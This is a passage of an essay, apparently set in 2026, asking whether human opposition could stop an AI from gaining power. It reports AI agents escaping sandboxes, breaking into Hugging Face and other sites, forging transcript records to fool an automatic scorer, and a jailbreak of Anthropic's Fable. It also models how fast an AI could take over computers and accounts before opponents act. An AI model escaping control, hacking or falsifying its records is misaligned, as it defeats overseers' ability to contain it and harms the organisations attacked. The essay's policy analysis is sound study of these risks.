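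People directed both campaigns in OpenAI's latest report on covert influence. On 8 October 2026, the company announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts connected with one Russian and one Iranian operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes both. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America under a false identity. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and they produced much of its published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors.

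| | Russian operation | Iranian operation |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI found | False claims that led to fact-checks and official denials | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Other evidence of reach | Some fake documents and recordings circulated online | One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers; social media comments drew few likes, views or replies |
| Who was behind it | Evidence of links to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania | Accounts that appeared to be in Iran; no person or organisation named |

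OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, and they were the first it had reported that it considered high-impact (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* put an earlier campaign in the lowest category because it stayed on one platform and most of its posts got little or no response.

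These ratings and counts measure how far material spread. An outlet's 2 million followers did not all read the article, and those who did may not have believed it. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still uncertain whether such campaigns change public opinion. OpenAI thought the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

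The operators also helped to expose themselves by using ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. These reports revealed campaigns that nobody had connected with Russia, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). If the operators had used an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI could not have read the reports. Even though OpenAI had this access, the earliest Iranian article it found dates from July 2025, fifteen months before the announcement. As with foiled coups, the record includes only the operations that someone discovered.

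### What each remedy can answer

Four measures could make attribution easier. An agent identifier is a code that an AI agent presents to a website or office, naming the system and the person or company responsible for it. A provenance mark is a label or hidden signal showing that an AI produced a text, picture or recording. Provider logs are an AI company's records of what its systems received, wrote and did. Incident reporting means telling regulators, other companies or the public when something goes wrong.

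| Remedy | Did something happen? | Did an AI do it? | Which AI, and whose? | Was it following instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | No | Yes, if the agent presents one | Yes, if the identifier is genuine | No |
| Provenance marks | No | Yes, if the mark survives | Sometimes | No |
| Provider logs | Only if someone checks them | Yes | Yes, for that provider's systems | Often |
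| Incident reporting | Yes | If the reporter knows | If the reporter knows | If someone investigates |

Agent identifiers would have helped inside OpenAI, where many agents used the same credentials for the shared software server, so nobody could tell from the login which agent had used it. Identifiers would have helped Hugging Face less, because the agents got in with other people's credentials. A website can turn away agents that present no identifier, but an agent using a person's account may look like that person. Identifiers work best for systems whose owners want to follow the rules, which would probably include the payroll assistant.

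Provenance marks depend on the cooperation of whoever makes or runs the AI. Rewriting a text can remove a hidden signal, and someone running an open-weight model can leave it out. Without marks, people have to guess from the writing. Suppose that detection software catches 90% of AI-drafted letters and wrongly flags 5% of the others (these numbers are invented). A legislator receives 10,000 letters, of which the payroll assistant drafted 2,000. The software flags 1,800 of these and 400 human letters, so about 82% of its flags are correct. If the assistant drafted only 100, the software flags 90 of them and 495 human letters, so about 15% of its flags are correct. Such software is more useful for spotting a large campaign than for judging any one letter.

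Even with a perfect mark, the legislator could not tell whether a letter was sincere. A user may have held the same opinion for years and wanted help with the spelling, or may never have thought about the subject until the assistant brought it up. The company's logs could show who raised the subject first, and in what share of conversations. But checking them would mean searching users' private political conversations, and many people would object to a company or government doing that.

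Outsiders who rely on logs also depend on the company that keeps them. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand transcripts and answered their questions, and they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. But the two sides agreed on a limited set of questions, which excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, and the investigators could not run the research model themselves. One reader on the forum LessWrong called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes. If companies would not agree, the reader wanted the law to require this in serious cases.

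According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers should be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. That access would help them establish why an agent ignored its instructions, which a list of its actions can't show.

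Reporting is the only one of the four remedies that alerts others to an event they have not noticed. If OpenAI had told other companies in June that its agents were escaping their restrictions, Hugging Face might have had an obvious suspect in July. Instead, OpenAI's own staff had to work out the connection. Fifteen state attorneys general were still asking the company for details in August, CyberScoop reported.

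### Whether AI leaves more evidence than people do

Someone defending the opposition argument could reply that AI systems are easier to investigate than people, who can conspire in private and leave nothing in writing. The OpenAI agents planned the attack in writing, and much of their reasoning survived. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including passages in which agents acknowledged that they were exceeding their task. Hugging Face had also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base.

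This reply is strong once an investigation has started but weaker before then, because records don't help until somebody reads and understands them. OpenAI's agents, for example, had been leaving one another notes since May.

There may also be too much to read. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, and the main message board contained 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on computing and handed most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the agents lying but could not rule it out. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but these refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender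 from an attacker, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

The agents had also started to falsify their records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests aimed at deceiving the automatic scorer rather than people. The investigators expected more serious forgery to leave some intermediate cases for them to find, but they accepted that a good enough forgery might not be detectable from the transcripts.

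Someone willing to examine the records must also have access to them. The payroll company would have the conversations behind all 10,000 letters, but it would profit if the letters succeeded. A regulator could demand those conversations, but first someone would have to suspect that the letters were more than ordinary mail from voters.

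## How governments, the public and competitors have reacted to AI

Officials sometimes learn about a problem from a company. In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable AI models off the market about a day after Amazon's chief executive warned it about one of them. Investigators, voters and AI companies have since reacted in other ways. But these reactions support the argument that opposition would stop an AI from gaining power only if someone takes power away from an AI system or its maker. It also matters whether the people who do so object to the AI's own influence or to something else.

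### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few trusted organisations, which used it to find flaws in their own software. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak" for Fable, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, which he did that day.

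The next morning officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Just after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department sent an order that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

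This was fast, and it affected a product that Anthropic said it had released to hundreds of millions of people. But Fable had been available for only three days, so few firms could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. A similar order against the hypothetical payroll assistant in its third year of use would have stopped people's wages.

The evidence behind the order was also thin. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without one. It later tested several weaker models, and all of them could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, separately told Herrera and Nolan that the order was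 "on very shaky legal ground". If officials always acted this readily, they would probably stop some dangerous systems early but also many harmless ones.

The controls did not last long. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests than before.

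Some power has moved from AI companies to the US government. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a return to the status quo, which is true of Anthropic's products, but the company gave up some control over future ones. It promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models, report serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for government tests. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request.

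Officials feared that hostile people would use Fable to attack computer systems. Nobody in this dispute accused Fable itself of seeking power. Officials also had an older quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. In that earlier quarrel the government wanted fewer restrictions on AI, which shows that a government can be determined to control an AI system without wanting the system to do less.

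Some of the opposition abroad was to the US government. Sobhan reports that European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for Europe to depend less on foreign AI. This is balancing against the United States, and it would probably lead to more AI development.

### Investigations after the Hugging Face incident

Five weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Officials now had a real attack to respond to, and the company had admitted responsibility. *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (Dempsey) describes what American states did next, and *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers what the companies did. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US security and standards agencies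 added their own guidance in October.

| Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's announcement | Response | Did it restrict a model or its maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 13 | Fifteen state attorneys general ask OpenAI to preserve its records | No |
| 20 August | 30 | Alabama demands documents from OpenAI | No |
| 26 September | 67 | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | Yes, temporarily |
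| 28 September | 69 | OpenAI delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, temporarily |
| 30 September | 71 | California demands information from OpenAI | No |
| 20 October | 91 | Federal agencies publish ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue agents | No |

OpenAI imposed both actual restrictions on itself, after further incidents came to light. The state investigations may still lead to penalties, and the documents they produce could help people understand what happened. Dempsey thinks much of the activity may be "churn" but some of it could have a real effect.

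Existing laws are poorly suited to escapes by AI agents. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no federal law clearly requires an American company to report that its agents have escaped. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. But all three states define such incidents narrowly, and no escape so far has clearly met their definitions. The main federal law against hacking is hard to apply when an AI agent chose the target, because it requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission.

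The European Union had broader rules, but they were very new. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. It sent AI companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident to the office, which found the report inadequate and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the inquiry covered OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also hacked other organisations during tests.

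OpenAI may not have had to report the incident. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether even the Hugging Face incident was reportable, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches.

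A jailbreak with no known victims led to a ban within a day, while a real break-in led mostly to requests for documents. One likely reason is that the Commerce Department already had export controls, which officials could apply in an afternoon and which suited their worry about foreigners misusing Fable. They had no comparable tool for a company that had lost control of its own test. There was also less to withdraw after the break-in, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. Officials would have even less to act on if an AI gained influence through legal and popular steps.

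Governments also depended on companies to tell them what had happened. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that holds statistics on health spending. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering this to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Australia's prime minister announced the breach on 24 September. The agent had not reached any personal information, and OpenAI later apologised for sharing its findings so late. If the agent had been trying to gain power, it would have had 98 days before the public heard of the breach.

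### Companies that watch one another

Competitors have good reasons to look for faults in one another's AI systems, and they often have the expertise to find them. Amazon was not the only company to raise concerns about Fable. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) puts the total at six. Amazon reported a problem even though it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but nobody outside the company knows whether Jassy expected such a severe response.

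After the dispute, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The scale resembles the agreed limits that Weingast thought people need before they can act together, because companies and governments do not yet share an idea of when a jailbreak is bad enough to require action. But the companies drafting it are among those it would restrain. It also measures only how much a model helps an attacker, so an AI could get the best possible score while gaining influence over its own users.

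Outsiders have found problems too. In September the research organisation Transluce reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. The same month Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The evaluators can warn the public about a dangerous system but cannot stop its release.

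AI companies have also slowed their own work. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that blocks a model when it appears to be trying to escape a test. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

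In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, gave a median estimate that this last delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two or three days, so each day gained would take Anthropic two to three weeks of delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not agreed to wait. The delay may do more good through the security work than by postponing those capabilities.

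A company that pauses alone faces the same free-rider problem as a state that opposes a rising power alone. This helps explain why Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both called in September for stronger safety requirements or a slower pace, since a rule that bound every company would put each of them at less of a disadvantage than pausing alone. At the end of that month, six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, but signing was voluntary.

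### Polls, data centres and elections

Public concern about AI was already widespread before any of these incidents. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71% of respondents were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, 77% that people would use it to stir up political chaos, and 61% about how much electricity it needs. In a YouGov poll that summer, about four in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI itself could end the human race. But answering a survey takes little effort, and someone can hold this fear while using an AI assistant every day.

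Opposition to data centres takes more effort and has had clearer results. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns in the United States, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In the next three months, it counted 20 blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion, about two thirds of those it was tracking. These totals can exaggerate the effect on AI, because they refer to planned investment, many delayed projects may still go ahead, and a company that loses one site can look for another. Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland.

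AI then became an issue in the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, by the news site Transformer, concludes that AI probably decided few races apart from some local contests and ballot measures. Campaign groups backed by the AI industry did badly, while those that favoured stronger safety rules did well. Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much more likely. But the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and President Trump could veto its bills.

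Most of this public opposition concerns what companies and other people do with AI, or what AI does to jobs and household budgets. The same is true of many official proposals. A committee of the British Parliament, for example, called in 2026 for an independent AI regulator in response to problems such as the misuse of biometric data and fake images. The Hugging Face investigations and the companies' pauses are closer to the kind of reaction the opposition argument depends on, because AI agents had done things that nobody intended. But even these were reactions to break-ins. None of the cases here began because people thought an AI was gaining too much influence over its users.

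Opposition can limit an AI's power even when the opponents have other aims. Neighbours who block a data centre reduce the computing power available to AI companies, whatever their reasons for objecting. If a law passed to protect bookkeepers' jobs required a person to approve every large payment, it would restore one of the restrictions the payroll company had removed.

People's reasons for opposing AI still matter because they determine when opponents will be satisfied. A technology company can pay for its own power station, and a government can compensate people who lose their jobs. If voters then lost interest, the AI systems would have as much influence as before, and perhaps more data centres to run on.

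### What makes an event a warning shot

People disagree about whether a frightening event would shift public attention toward AI itself. In 2026 a group of researchers who want to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, proposed eight conditions that an event must meet to produce effective action. The last column below applies their conditions to the Hugging Face incident.

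| Condition | Meaning | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Met |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to respond | Probably met |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Weak: it injured nobody and barely touched most people's lives |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Partly met: the attack took days, but news of its scale and of similar cases emerged over two months |
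| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what people had thought plausible | Partly met: OpenAI called it "unprecedented", but safety researchers had long warned of such escapes |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Met, once OpenAI came forward |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Mixed: many critics blamed poor security at the companies |
| Available response | A suitable policy exists and has well-placed supporters | Weak in the United States and disputed in the European Union |

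Of the conditions, the incident best meets attribution, which is often the hardest to meet. The researchers think a pandemic that began with AI help would be terrifying but very hard to trace to AI, since scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. An attack on a power grid might be easier to trace. But either event could make people want more AI, to develop vaccines or defend computer networks.

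The weak backlash affected what companies did next. If an escape looks like a failure of the test environment, the natural remedy is a better test environment. OpenAI promised more isolated sandboxes and stricter requirements on how its models behave. Better sandboxes are useful, but they would not stop an AI from gaining influence with its users' permission.

The researchers conclude that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. This conclusion is easy to reach because they require an event to meet all eight of their conditions. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of being met, an event would meet all eight only 43% of the time. Governments also sometimes act when these conditions aren't met. In the Fable dispute, Amazon's report described no disaster and caused little public alarm, but it led to the strongest government action of the year. Still,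 removing one product for 19 days is much easier than halting a whole field of research.

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the essayist known as Gwern argues that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, a warning shot does no serious harm, so people can always decide that it revealed only a minor fault. His main example is Sydney, a personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Sydney threatened some users but couldn't carry out the threats, so many people found them funny. Microsoft adjusted the chatbot and the public got used to it. Gwern expects early attempts at manipulation to look clumsy in the same way. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot therefore hasn't committed to treating any particular event as one.

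He compares this to industrial accidents. Investigators often find that a factory had many small failures before an explosion, and that its managers grew more relaxed after each one because nothing terrible had followed. Something similar happened at OpenAI in June, when staff advised that the ExploitGym test could continue.

One way around Gwern's problem is to decide in advance what will count. The state laws on "critical safety incidents" try to do this, but if legislators set the threshold too high, a company can point out that hundreds of agents attacking another firm did not clearly reach it.

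*Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reason for pessimism. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers identified the probable cause and changed the spacecraft. AI companies cannot trace bad behaviour to its source in this way, so they train a model until the behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that any AI weak enough to fail will seem unlike the superintelligence they fear, so people may draw the wrong lesson from its failure.

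Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, it would not be news. In 2026 such attempts were in the news for months, and prosecutors, prime ministers and the AI companies themselves responded. The two were too pessimistic about how much attention the attempts would get, but their doubts about what people would do with that attention have held up better so far.

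They also argue that a crisis tends to help people who already have a plan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who had long wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used them to do so, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. The Fable order fits this pattern. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released the model, so some officials already knew what they wanted to do when Jassy's warning reached the government.

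### Whether leaders need a disaster

Another writer on AI risk argued in 2026 that governments may act without any warning shot. Politicians can usually wait for a disaster before regulating something, because the disaster is unlikely to kill them or remove them from power, but a sufficiently capable AI might do either. The writer expects politicians to treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival state once they understand this. Governments grasped what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union at least claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament.

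The writer adds that public concern has grown quickly since the start of 2026, and that job losses could turn people against AI even if no system ever escapes. One reader replied that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional, so an abstract argument will not move them, but that vivid fictional scenarios might work in place of a real disaster.

The nuclear comparison supports only part of this argument. Leaders understood the danger early, but the American government responded by building the bomb, partly because it feared Germany would build one first. Postwar disarmament talks failed, the Soviet Union tested its own weapon in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had tens of thousands of warheads. Leaders who believe a technology will determine who holds power have a strong reason to control it, and often an equally strong reason to get it before their rivals.

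American policy shows signs of both motives. On 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted its controls on Fable, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. The government had kept such a model from foreigners for more than two weeks, but had not asked Anthropic to stop developing more powerful ones.

The argument also works only if leaders feel personally threatened. An AI that could break into military networks might frighten them, as Mythos apparently frightened some officials. But the payroll assistant pays their constituents' wages and helps those constituents write letters, so a politician would probably see voting to restrict it as a bigger threat to her position than the assistant itself.

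## Whether opposition can act in time

Politicians who do feel threatened by an AI still need time to act. Opposition works only if it limits the AI before the AI gains so much influence that nobody can take it back.

### A simple model of the delay

The response lag has four consecutive stages. Detection lasts from the first detectable sign of a bid for power until someone notices. Attribution lasts until people know which system is responsible and who is behind it. Agreement lasts until people with enough authority decide what to do, and action lasts until their decision takes effect.

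Suppose that an AI's share of all the influence in a society doubles every T. Opponents could first detect it at a level d, and they cannot reverse it once it passes a level c. Growing from d to c takes log₂(c/d) doublings, so opposition arrives in time if

detection + attribution + agreement + action < T × log₂(c/d).

If d is 0.1% and c is 10%, influence has to grow a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings. Opponents have about 40 months if the doubling time T is six months, but only about 13 weeks if T is two weeks.

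Suppose, with invented numbers, that detection takes three months, attribution one, agreement eight and action two, for a total of 14 months. If T is six months, the AI's influence has grown about fivefold, to 0.5%, by the time opponents act, and they still have plenty of time. If T is two weeks, the AI's influence passes 10% within days of detection.

The thresholds are only illustrative, but the formula shows which improvements would help most. A detector ten times as sensitive would detect the AI 3.3 doublings earlier, giving opponents 20 more months if T is six months but less than seven more weeks if T is two weeks. Slowing the growth helps more, because T multiplies the number of doublings. A rule that kept an AI from doubling its influence more than once a year would give opponents over six and a half years to act.

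Steady exponential growth is also an assumption. Real growth slows as an AI runs out of people to influence, but on a standard S-shaped curve most of the slowing comes after 10%, so it gives opponents almost no extra time. Sudden jumps matter more, because a contract to run a government's payments might take an AI from 1% to 10% in a day, skipping half of the 6.6 doublings.

Opponents can have enough time to act and still use it badly. On Stark's curve for early Christianity, the number of Christians doubled about every 21 years, passing 0.1% of the Roman Empire's population around the year 162 and 10% around 299. The government had those 137 years to respond, but its harshest persecution didn't begin until 303, and Christianity was legal ten years later.

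### How fast AI systems work

In September 2026 about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they took about 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to write a version of the proof that a computer could check. OpenAI had started the project only that week, after hearing a rumour. Once the problem looked promising, it moved agents from other famous problems, while few human organisations could reassign thousands of specialists in the middle of a week.

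Agents have also done long projects that people had already planned. Since 2024 mathematicians had been rewriting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer could check every step, a job they expected to take years. Dozens of agents finished it in 11 days (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents later repeated the work in 28.7 hours, though their job was easier because they started with 47 results that the first team had already proved.

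Mathematics suits AI agents unusually well because they can divide up the work, check each step immediately with software, and continue without anyone's permission. By contrast, an AI that wanted a government contract would have to wait for someone to sign it.

Longer trends may be a better guide to T. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with about 50% success. METR (2026) reports that this length doubled around every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newer figures suggest growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Revenue growth has also sped up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. These rates imply doubling times of about seven, five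 and four months.

If influence doubled every four months, opponents would have about 27 months. But a company that keeps firm control of its AI can earn a lot of revenue without the AI gaining power of its own.

AI now also helps build better AI, which could shorten T further. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If influence grew in proportion to these abilities, a twofold speed-up would cut the 40 months to 20, and the full range would give 14 to 36 months.

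Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. Opponents could therefore learn late that they had less time than they thought.

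### How fast institutions respond

Governments have taken anything from a day to several years to respond to a threat or a new technology.

| Response | Counted from | Counted to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's warning, 11 June 2026 | Order, 12 June 2026 | 1 day |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | Leak of users' data, 20 March 2023 | Order, 30 March 2023 | 10 days |
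| Coalition against Iraq | Invasion of Kuwait, August 1990 | Start of the air war, January 1991 | 5½ months |
| California's law on advanced AI | Bill introduced, January 2025 | Law in force, January 2026 | 12 months |
| Alliance against Germany, Italy and Japan | Invasion of Poland, September 1939 | Declaration by United Nations, January 1942 | 28 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Law in force, August 2024 | 39 months |

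These are well-known cases, not a random sample. Only the two emergency orders would fit into 13 weeks. The EU law would just fit into 40 months, but the AI Office could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models for another two years. California's time also understates the delay, because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill from the same senator in 2024. The law took almost two years if counted from that bill.

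Much of the difference comes from how long it takes to reach agreement. In the emergency cases, a few officials already had the authority to act. The United Nations Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait the same day and imposed sanctions four days later, and much of the remaining time went into moving troops. The alliance of 1942 took far longer because the Soviet Union and the United States joined the war against Germany only after Germany or Japan had attacked them. For lawmakers, the technology also changes while they negotiate. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the EU proposal, and lawmakers had to rework the rules on general-purpose models.

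The fastest responses were also the shortest. Italy let ChatGPT return after about four weeks, and the American controls on Fable lasted 19 days. Bans this short gain opponents only a few weeks unless they use the time to prepare a more lasting response.

### What an AI cannot hurry

An AI also has to wait, because winning people's trust, building hardware and changing laws all take time, however fast it thinks.

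Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law for a similar problem. If an AI does a share f of a project k times as fast as people would, the whole project takes

(1 − f) + f/k

of its original time. Suppose that a project would take people two years, and that an AI does its part 100 times as fast. If that part is half the work, the project still takes about a year. If it is 90%, the project takes less than three months. So the force of this reply depends on how much of a bid for power consists of waiting for other people or for construction.

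The best support for the reply is the time it takes to expand hardware production. The chip maker TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in 2020 and began production there in late 2024. Better planning could not have eliminated physical delays such as waiting for concrete to set. But an AI may not need new hardware if it can take over existing machines. In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer doubled the number of machines it had infected about every 8.5 seconds at first, and it reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. At that initial rate, the 6.6 doublings in the model would take less than a minute.

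Trust grows more slowly, though sometimes only a little. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. Firms took longer to let the hypothetical payroll assistant pay their staff, but its owner can now replace the underlying model overnight, and the new model starts with the same users and access to their accounts.

Slow lawmaking hinders whichever side needs the law to change. An AI that wanted the right to own property would have to wait for legislators. The payroll assistant needed no new law for any of its permissions, but the regulator needed a new rule to restore the one-hour limit, so the delay helped the assistant.

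The table gives rough judgements about how fast an AI could gain different kinds of power.

| Kind of power | Time to gain it | What slows it | How people could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoveries and plans | Hours to days | Computing power | They mostly could not, once copies exist |
| Control of connected computers | Minutes to days | Good security | Disconnect and rebuild the machines |
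| Money in bank accounts | Hours to days | Banks' checks | Freeze accounts and reverse payments |
| Users of a product | Weeks to months | Habit and competitors | Withdraw the product |
| Firms' dependence | Months to years | Replacing staff and software | Rehire, retrain and rebuild |
| Data centres and factories | Months to years | Construction and electricity | Seize them or cut the power |
| Legal authority | Months to years | Votes and courts | Repeal the law |

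People can often take back fairly quickly what an AI can take in minutes. Restarting a computer removed the Slammer worm from it. In 2016 thieves used stolen credentials to order transfers of almost $1 billion from the Bangladeshi central bank's account in New York. They timed the orders for a weekend, but most were never paid, and the thieves got away with $81 million. Discoveries are an exception, because nobody can make people or machines forget a new way of breaking into software. People's dependence on an AI takes years to build and is also slow to undo, so an AI that gained power this way would give opponents more time to act but make acting harder.

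An AI could gain influence slowly at first and then quickly. Suppose its influence doubles every six months as firms adopt it, and reaches 3.2% after two and a half years. Opponents who extend the trend would expect it to take almost ten more months to pass 10%. If the AI then starts taking over computers and accounts, and its doubling time T falls to two weeks, they would have just over three weeks. The bottlenecks that slowed the AI for most of its rise would no longer protect them.

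### Defenders with their own AI

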